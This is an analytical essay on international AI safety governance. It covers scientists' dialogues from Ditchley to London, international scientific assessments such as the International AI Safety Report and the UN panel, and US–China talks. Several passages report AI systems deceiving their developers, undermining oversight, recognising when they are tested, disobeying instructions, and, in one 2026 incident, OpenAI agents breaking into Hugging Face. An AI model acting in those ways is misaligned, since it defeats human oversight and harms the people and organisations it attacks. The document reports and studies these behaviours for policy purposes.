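The first dialogue took place on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, includes part of the scientists' statement. They warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They asked for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI, but at this stage they mainly wanted to show that Chinese and Western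 scientists shared this worry.

The scientists were more specific in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. They proposed forbidding the development of systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day, they presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to IDAIS, the officials were enthusiastic, but it does not name them or mention any promises. In September 2025, a much larger group of public figures asked governments for the same red lines.

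A red line is only useful if someone can tell when a developer is about to cross it. The third dialogue, in Venice that September, concentrated on this problem. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) sets out its three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness: national AI safety authorities would agree to register models, report incidents and make contingency plans. They would also set "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger action.
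- Safety assurance: before releasing a model above a certain capability threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, meaning a detailed argument, with evidence, that the model is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's work, and monitoring would continue after release.
- Verification research: governments and philanthropists would pay for methods that let a state check safety claims made by companies and by other states.

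Excerpts in Noema describe how the plan might be enforced. An international body would first coordinate the national authorities and could later set standards for verification. Countries could then refuse market access to anyone who broke the standards. A company that ignored an appeal from scientists might well take notice if it risked losing its customers in Europe or China.

The signatories wrote that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". A public good benefits everyone once it exists, so each country is tempted to let others pay for it. In *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai found the statement clear about what governments should do but rather vague about what could go wrong.

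The fourth statement answered part of that criticism. At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the scientists discussed evidence that AI systems deceive people and wrote that some systems had already shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Sixteen months earlier, the Beijing signatories had proposed a ban on systems that could deceive their creators. The Shanghai statement suggests that developers had since built such systems, or something close to them, and that nothing happened because no government had agreed to enforce the ban.

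In Shanghai the participants therefore asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted governments to require safety evaluations before and after release, and researchers to design systems that are safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later. As in Beijing, they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

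### The turn to cyberattacks in London

The scientists met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published their full statement in English and Chinese. The statement is much more detailed than its predecessors and deals mainly with criminals and terrorists. The signatories expected that, within a year, people with very little capacity of their own could carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They thought biological misuse would follow soon after.

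Their central proposal is that governments and developers set thresholds of hacking ability above which a model must be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. They wanted these rules in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Trusted defenders would get a model early so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. A delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot take them back. Many Chinese companies release their models this way, so the Chinese participants were agreeing to rules that would place a considerable burden on their own country's developers.

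For biology, they wanted governments to create levels of oversight like those biologists use for dangerous laboratory work, and to make DNA manufacturers screen their orders. They also asked developers of open-weight models to try removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they accepted that this would only help temporarily.

The London statement is also less ambitious in that it contains no red lines, no new international body and no method for the United States and China to check each other's claims. Each leading country would instead build its own capacity to test models. This may be realistic, since both governments fear terrorists and can address that threat without accepting limits on their own power.

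The statement was about attackers who do not work for states, which left out some of the problem. In February 2026, two months before he signed it, Bengio had told Transformer about the use of Anthropic's Claude Code in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The English and Chinese versions define those attackers differently. The English version defines a "non-state actor" as an individual, a criminal group or another non-governmental entity that can and wants to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers those who act without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacked foreign targets under a government contract would arguably fit the English definition but not the Chinese one.

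The versions also differ on the stakes. The English text refers to trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the official Chinese translation refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These are probably translation errors, which do little harm in a statement with no legal force, but similar errors in a treaty would let each side rely on its own version.

Three months after the London dialogue, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attackers were the AI systems themselves, rather than people using them. The signatories had been right that serious AI cyberattacks were close, but they had listed loss of control among the broader risks still ahead.

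### Where the ideas went in China

The scientists presented two of their statements to senior officials in China, which makes it an obvious place to look for influence. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policy. He may know this from his own contacts, but he helped found the dialogues and did not name a policy.

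The closest match is China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. The framework warns that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The Beijing list had included self-copying and power-seeking six months earlier. This timing is consistent with the dialogues having influenced the framework, but researchers had written about both dangers for years, and the drafters could have learned of them from that work.

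The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, is also less similar to the Venice statement than its wording suggests. The translation in Geopolitechs (2025) describes artificial intelligence as "a potential international public good". The Venice signatories had used almost the same phrase ten months earlier, but about AI safety. Calling AI a public good implies that countries should spread the technology more widely, whereas calling safety one implies that they should share protection against the technology, which might mean spreading it more slowly.

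In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for early warning and emergency response systems. The wording resembles the Venice proposals. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that works on the risk of losing control of AI, quotes the speech. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford University project, calls the speech Xi's first known reference specifically to losing control of AI.

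DigiChina doubts, however, that he meant the same thing as the scientists. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power. A government could pursue that aim without testing whether a model deceives its developers.

Chinese leaders also had their own advisers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might escape control. He did not sign any of the first four statements. MIRI traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue, so the dialogues did not create Chinese officials' interest in the subject, though they may have strengthened it.

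The most recent possible path of influence runs through Yao. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that his institute there co-hosted a private meeting on 18 July 2026. The China AI Safety and Development Association organised the meeting, which covered evaluation, standards and cooperation. Three months earlier, Yao and the other London signatories had urged countries to protect critical infrastructure and learn to evaluate models. This is good evidence that Yao carried the subject from London to the meeting, but not that any Chinese regulator acted on it.

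### Companies, Washington and other scientists

Anthropic published its first policy linking safeguards to capability thresholds in September 2023, a month before the first meeting, so the basic idea of a company safety framework did not come from the dialogues.

A Chinese case is more promising evidence of influence. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which was co-hosting that month's dialogue, published a risk framework that uses the term "red lines" for intolerable levels of danger. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. Concordia AI, whose head signed the Shanghai statement, helped write the framework. Some influence is likely because the same few people work on both the dialogues and the framework, but it could just as easily have run from the laboratory to the dialogues.

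The external auditing in the White House accord resembles the independent audits proposed in Venice. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points out that the accord does not seem to go much beyond what companies had already promised. The accord also relies on voluntary commitments, which the London signatories had called insufficient.

The October 2026 letter from about 400 scientists looks more like the Venice plan. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Hinton and Bengio signed both documents, so the resemblance shows that they have been consistent. It is less clear whether governments are listening. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said existing European law was enough to deal with rogue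 AI.

Some personal links are well documented. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. Zeng Yi, who signed the first three statements, sat on a United Nations advisory body, and another Venice signatory chaired the European committee that writes technical standards for AI. SCAI's *Fynn HEIDE* (2025) lists the Forum's director as a contributor to a Singapore conference on AI. Haas would tell researchers to look for this kind of overlap. But these people were already prominent and would probably have held most of their posts without the dialogues.

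So far, the dialogues have brought proposals to Chinese officials in person and given scientists from both countries a common vocabulary, but no public document traces a government decision to one of the statements. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, marks the Venice text as "enacted", but only in the sense that its signatories issued it.

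Daniel Kalish has argued that great-power competition kept the AI safety community from gaining lasting influence. Trump's view of AI as a race with China fits this argument, as does the disappearance of mutual checking from the London statement. But rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the Cold War rivalry was fiercer and Kennedy and Khrushchev still argued over a Pugwash proposal. Rivalry seems to do the most damage when leaders think they can win, which neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could easily believe after the Cuban missile crisis.

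### How far the comparison with Pugwash goes

Pugwash and the dialogues both began with famous scientists and private money, and both relied on participants who could talk to their own governments. The dialogues have an advantage because Chinese participants helped found them, whereas no Soviets signed Russell's manifesto when he published it.

Their access to governments is uneven, though. All five meetings took place in England, Italy or China, and the organisers report presentations to senior Chinese officials but none to senior American ones. Esra Cuhadar's comparison of Israeli–Palestinian talks found that processes that reached only one side's decision makers did worse, which suggests that this is a serious weakness. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists had to find American partners who could reach Congress, whereas today the Forum is itself American and the people it most needs to reach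 are in Washington.

The 1962 proposal was also more specific. The six scientists in London offered a particular device for a dispute that negotiators were already having, and Kennedy could ask his advisers how many black boxes he needed and where to put them. The Venice signatories asked governments to fund research into verification because nobody yet had a comparable device to offer, which gave a president much less to respond to.

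Physicists in 1957 also agreed about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, even when they disagreed about policy. But AI researchers disagree about whether a system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, even after the incidents of 2026.

Bengio thinks AI is like nuclear weapons in the most important respect, which is that countries have a rational interest in an agreement. As he told Transformer, "you want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa". He is probably right about that interest, but governments had the same one for decades during the Cold War and acted on it only when they could accept the inspections or did not need any.

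It is also early to judge. The best evidence for Pugwash comes from letters between heads of government. If a Chinese or American official has written something similar about the dialogues, it is probably secret, and historians may not see it for thirty years.

### Who speaks for whom

The easiest criticism to document is that the group is narrow. No signatory of the first four statements lists an employer in Africa, South America, India or Russia. Most participants accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, as do the main donors. The list that records Tallinn's gift to the dialogues also shows $4 million for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. A minister can therefore learn little from the group's "consensus" about what AI researchers in general believe.

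The organisers can reply that a small group of people who already agree on the danger can make more progress in three days than a representative group could, and that the United States and China matter most because they build most of the frontier systems. This is a good defence of the meetings but a weaker one of the statements, because a plan to shut countries out of markets for breaking global standards would affect many countries that had no one at the meetings. The absence of OpenAI, Google and Meta from the lists is a more practical problem, since those companies would have to implement the safety cases and delays.

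Other critics worry about the dialogues' closeness to the Chinese government. A professor in Beijing cannot easily criticise official policy, and the government can use a friendly conference to look responsible while it continues to build whatever it likes. The London statement's omission of attacks by states shows how this might work in practice, though the omission benefited American intelligence agencies as well as Chinese ones. Participants had to leave the subject out to agree on a joint text.

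Excluding people with official connections would solve the problem but make the dialogues pointless, because Fu Ying and Wei Kai are useful for having the ear of Chinese officials. The statements have also asked for things that no government finds comfortable, including international checks on its own claims. Readers could reasonably treat each statement as the most that people in both systems felt able to sign, and use other sources to learn what either government is doing.

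Another concern is that the meetings help a rival build better AI. The risk is real for some subjects. A developer can use a test of a model's hacking ability to decide what to train it to do, and a detailed account of a company's safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them. The London signatories saw the same danger in biology and asked that research on defences be "structured to avoid advancing offensive capabilities as a byproduct". Outsiders cannot check what participants say in private.

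Still, most of the participants are academics who publish their work, and few have access to the leading companies' secrets. Some knowledge is also worth sharing, like the drawing of a remote lock for nuclear weapons that Donald Brennan let Lev Artsimovich keep. A method that stops an AI system from deceiving its developers would also be worth sharing. It is harder to decide whether to share a method that only makes the system more reliable, because it could prevent an accident but also make the system more useful to an army.

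## International scientific assessments of AI

The signatories of the five statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety could recommend whatever they agreed on, because no government had commissioned the statements. Governments have also asked scientists to assess what is known about AI, usually on the understanding that the scientists leave policy to governments. Three such assessments came out in 2026. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, appeared in February. The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, followed in July.

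The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, is the obvious model for all the international scientific assessments of AI. But governments have much more control over the IPCC's conclusions than over those of the AI assessments.

| | Who gave the mandate | Who chooses the authors | What governments can do to the text | What it may recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
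| International AI Safety Report | Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | The chair, whom Britain appointed | Comment through nominees | No policies |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | The conference organisers | Contribute through officials who attend | Research priorities |
| UN panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | The Secretary-General proposes and the Assembly appoints | Nothing | No policies |
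| IPCC | Member governments | Its elected bureau, mostly from government nominees | Approve the summary line by line | No policies |

### Who writes the reports

Governments can comment on the Safety Report but cannot change it. Their nominees give only technical feedback, which a writing team of more than 30 people uses at its discretion (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Britain has a larger role than other governments. It commissioned the report and hosts the secretariat in its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts.

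The Singapore Consensus comes out of a conference that Singapore's government held in April 2025 and again in May 2026. Singapore AISI lists more than 100 contributors, including officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU and researchers from an academy under China's industry ministry. Two of the seven writing coordinators work for the Singaporean agency that ran the secretariat. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei also contributed, so the conference brought together more of the competing companies than the dialogues have.

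The UN panel has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed 40 members to three-year terms, with no more than two from any country. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists eight members from Africa and one each from India, Brazil and Russia. The first four lists of dialogue signatories included no one from these places. The panel's members serve as individuals and decide the content of its reports themselves.

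UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the Independent Scientific Panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's report did not establish that independence.

The three groups are not independent of one another. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on Singapore's steering committee. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded the dialogues with him, also sit on that committee and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Two of the three lead writers in Singapore, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the Safety Report. When the three accounts agree, it is partly because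 some of the same people produced them. A government that distrusts Bengio could also cite his involvement as a reason to discount all three.

### What they concluded in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, instead mentioned tasks of "multiple hours". Both can be true, since agents sometimes succeed at tasks they cannot do reliably, but a minister who read only the press release would have had a different impression of what agents can do.

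The International AI Safety Report warned that pre-release tests had become less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. It also considered whether AI could escape human control with no clear way for people to regain it, and judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

The UN panel covered more topics, including chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, AI-generated images of child abuse, and the concentration of computing power. It estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. According to the UN's web page for the *Preliminary Report*, the report's central warning is that safeguards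 are not keeping pace with capabilities.

The contributors in Singapore wrote more bluntly that behaviour which undermines human oversight was "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They estimated that models anyone can download were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also made society's ability to withstand AI accidents and misuse a fourth main area of research, because prevention was not enough. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

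Some of these differences come from the reports' cutoff dates. The Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025, while the UN panel's figures ran to May 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks after the UN report came out. The attack did not quite refute the Safety Report, since OpenAI contained the agents, but officials who still relied on the February report would have been poorly prepared. Bengio's team had already published an interim update in October 2025 because, as they wrote in Transformer, the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

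Some assessments also apply the ban on recommendations less strictly than others. Singapore AISI says the Consensus is "not a policy document", but the Consensus has a chapter on implications for policymakers. The contributors also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and gave the general policy opinion that developers needed stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

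The UN panel was stricter about avoiding recommendations. At its launch, just after the US government had lifted restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

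### Why the climate panel lets governments edit

The IPCC also avoids prescribing policy, but governments have final approval of its summaries. Scientists write long chapters and answer thousands of comments on the drafts. Delegates from the member governments then meet for several days to go through the summary for policymakers and must reach consensus on every line. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters without editing them.

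The procedure is meant to stop a government from disputing later what it has already approved. It is slow, and a full round of reports takes five to seven years. It also lets governments remove facts that might be used against them. In 2014 delegates cut figures from a summary because they grouped countries' emissions by income, which could have affected negotiations over which countries should cut emissions the most. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

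Approval has also bound governments less than one might expect. In October 2018 they approved the IPCC's summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, but two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not agree to "welcome" the report. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, even though membership gave it a veto over every line of such summaries.

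If governments had to approve an AI report line by line, it would probably be too outdated to be useful by the time it was published. Ressa said the UN panel wrote its report in about a month and a half, and that its numbers already felt old. Even when governments don't take part, scientists face pressure to compromise. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to agree and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. With more time, the members could have published their disagreements at greater length.

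### The American position and what it cost

The first Safety Report, in January 2025, listed the US Department of Commerce among its government participants. The 2026 edition lists nominees from China and 28 other countries but none from the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. The government has not said whether it objected to the content or to joining an international exercise.

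The refusal fits the administration's general attitude. Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

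Individual Americans still take part in both assessments. Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer are on the UN panel, and many of the Safety Report's writers work at American universities, so the American refusal probably did little harm to the report's quality. The larger loss was in access and political weight. Brookings reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access. Some of the best evidence about frontier AI therefore goes to a government that supports neither assessment and has no duty to share it with them.

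By going without a nominee, the United States also gave up the chance to object to weak arguments before publication. American officials will still have to deal with these reports, whether or not they back them, because other governments read them.

### The Geneva dialogue

The UN panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could take part, alongside companies, academics and campaign groups. Six months of consultations beforehand had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

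Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computers, data and institutions to use and oversee AI. Governments had good reason to want it, since the UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A ministry that cannot test a model cannot enforce a safety rule, so governments that put capacity first may care just as much about safety. But much of what counts as capacity-building helps countries adopt AI without making it safer. The ranking also treats governments as one group, which may hide large differences between those that build frontier AI and those that buy it.

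The UN already does a great deal of this work, but it is not very organised. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing sessions, a UNESCO official counted 623 AI projects across 66 UN bodies, and only 87 of the projects involved more than one body. Officials launched an improved directory to help governments find the training on offer.

The American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. At a Brookings discussion later that month, some participants called the Geneva meeting poorer countries' first real opportunity to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The panel has a three-year term, but the General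 Assembly has authorised only one more meeting of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report is due.

### Where the reports have been used

The best example of the Safety Report's use is California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Brookings, the law's reporting rules draw on the Safety Report and on California's own expert report on frontier AI. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California report, also belong to the Safety Report's writing group. The Safety Report therefore plausibly influenced the law, but its contribution is hard to separate from what its writers told California directly.

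Brookings also reports that participants in its July discussion saw the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) in Chinese AI law, where the categories were guiding work on tracking incidents. Brookings names neither the speakers nor the law. If they are right, China and California would have borrowed from the same document, although sorting risks into these categories commits a government to very little.

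In Europe, Bengio and Marietje Schaake, one of the Safety Report's senior advisers, each chaired a group that helped draft the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. This fits Haas's account of experts carrying their ideas into official posts, though both could probably have obtained these roles without the report.

The reports' closest official users are probably the government AI institutes, which Britain and the United States began setting up in 2023 to test advanced models. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the EU formed an international network. China is not a member. The network has run joint tests to see whether institutes in different countries get the same results from the same model. Any common safety standard would require such agreement. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done that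 June.

So far, the institutes have visibly contributed more to the assessments than they have gained from them. The British institute runs the Safety Report's secretariat, and staff from several institutes contributed to the Singapore Consensus, though its list of contributors includes nobody from the American institute. A research agenda could help the institutes decide what to test together, but it has little effect unless someone pays for the research.

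### Whether shared facts lead to shared rules

Ressa told reporters that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place", and that she hoped governments could do the same. Governments cannot easily negotiate about a danger if one of them denies it exists, and a shared scientific account saves them from arguing about definitions. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later.

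But the climate case also shows that policy can fail even after governments agree on the facts. The United States helped approve the IPCC's 1995 finding that humans were influencing the climate and signed the Kyoto Protocol, but never ratified it. The test ban is harder to explain with the theory. Governments agreed to a partial ban in 1963, while experts were still arguing about detection, but adopted a full ban only in 1996, long after seismologists had largely solved the detection problem.

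Participants in a Brookings discussion in summer 2026 thought that international accounts of AI's risks were converging. That same summer, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, and the United States chose a voluntary system. The participants placed most of their hopes for the autumn in cooperation between the United States and China rather than in another report.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Two governments could accept everything in the Safety Report and still disagree about which mistake is worse. The Geneva rankings also reflect different priorities, and better evidence would not necessarily reconcile them. Shared findings are more likely to affect what a rule contains, as they seem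 to have done in California, than whether governments want one.

This limits what any panel can achieve, but how governments set one up still matters. The argument for a formal mandate is that governments find it harder to dismiss scientists they appointed or nominated, and that officials can arrange access that volunteers cannot. Independent groups can work faster and say more. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 asked for legally binding rules on dangerous models, which neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel could have done. But a minister could more easily dismiss them as a self-selected group.

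The AI panels combine an official mandate with control over their own text to try to get the advantages of both. They have gained legitimacy this way and have been fairly quick, but they have gained much less access to developers' information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves, and participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders could see little of how companies manage risk internally. An international panel with the right to inspect unpublished test results would learn things that no group of volunteers could, but governments have not given any of these panels that right.

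## Unofficial and official talks between the United States and China

None of these panels can negotiate, and any international limit on frontier AI would need the agreement of the United States and China. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in May 2024 and did not do so again for more than two years. Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. Their organisers hope to make official talks easier, partly by showing diplomats what the other side might accept.

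### Two nuclear precedents

The US National Academy of Sciences committee that met Velikhov's group in the 1980s began a similar exchange with Chinese scientists in 1988. Some of the Chinese participants came from the institutes that design China's nuclear weapons. The two groups often had trouble with vocabulary. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also suggests threatening someone into obedience, so an American who praised deterrence could seem to be praising blackmail.

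In 2008 the two groups published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in both languages. In 2015 the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers published an official glossary, and China led the work. The scientists may well have shown Chinese officials that such a project was useful and safe. But agreeing to a glossary commits a government to very little, and China has never accepted a limit on the number of its warheads.

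The second exchange was more practical. In the mid-1990s, the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began working with Chinese nuclear scientists on arms-control verification and on protecting nuclear material from theft. In July 1998, they jointly demonstrated a system in Beijing for guarding and tracking such material. The exchanges ended after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China in May 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

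Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of spying for China, and prosecutors charged him with 59 offences. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one, mishandling secret information, and the government dropped the rest. He was never convicted of spying, but the laboratories did not resume the programme. The Academy's talks continued, probably in part because they took place in conference rooms and did not require access to secret sites.

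A joint project between American and Chinese AI laboratories would face similar suspicion. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

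### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington organize the longest-running unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which began in October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). More than 30 people attended the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025. They included Da Wei, the international relations scholar who directs CISS, and Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden.

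Most members are specialists in defence and foreign policy, unlike the computer scientists who sign the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They know more than those scientists about how a general might react to a false alarm, but less about whether a technical safeguard works. In Dubai, the members discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through specific scenarios. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) adds that they compared what each side meant by "loss of control".

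That work resembles the nuclear glossary, and AI needs a glossary at least as much. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American talking about preventing accidents and a Chinese official talking about protecting the state may mistakenly think they are discussing the same thing.

In September 2026, shortly before President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, two of the participants published proposals. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered it.

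Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed explicit bans on letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since otherwise the two countries could use the phrase to justify very different systems. Finally, he proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. With a hotline, the first country could at least explain that the response was unauthorised or still under investigation.

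Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. Sisson's rule would be hard to check, because the victim of a cyberattack cannot tell whether a person approved it. The rule could still be useful, since a government that had promised to keep humans in charge would find it harder to blame a machine for an attack and would have more reason to control its systems.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

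At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No public document seems to connect this statement to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, although the dialogue was then five years old and seems a natural place for the idea to have started. The report on the 2026 proposals says the dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions", but does not connect it to the Lima statement.

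The dialogue is not needed to explain why the United States agreed to the statement. The United States had adopted the same principle for its own forces in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now researches AI policy, writes in ChinaTalk that the two governments also worked on the subject directly, launching a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024.

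If the dialogue made a difference, it was more likely in Beijing. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who later signed several of the AI scientists' statements, led the Chinese side in the dialogue's early years. She could have assured officials that the American request was not a trap, but that is only a plausible guess. China also gave up little by making the promise, since no Chinese leader was likely to want a machine to make that decision for him.

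The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyse the warning data a leader would use to make that decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the principle an important point of agreement, but noted signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into their nuclear systems. Jiang's 2026 proposals build on what Biden and Xi said, so the clearest influence in this case ran from the official talks to the unofficial ones.

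### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, was mostly an exchange of complaints. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that they later agreed to hold a second round. That round did not take place before Biden left office.

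Unofficial talks helped fill the gap. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework, has counted 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety "between China and the West". Other meetings cover AI among several subjects. Participants in a dialogue on the digital economy discussed AI alongside semiconductors and mobile networks, and considered proposals for more communication between the two governments, according to the consensus agreement (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). In August 2026, Chinese officials and think tanks met the Asia Society and other Americans in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue that included AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

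The official talks restarted because the two leaders wanted them. Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

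The first meeting took place that September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, led the meeting. During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

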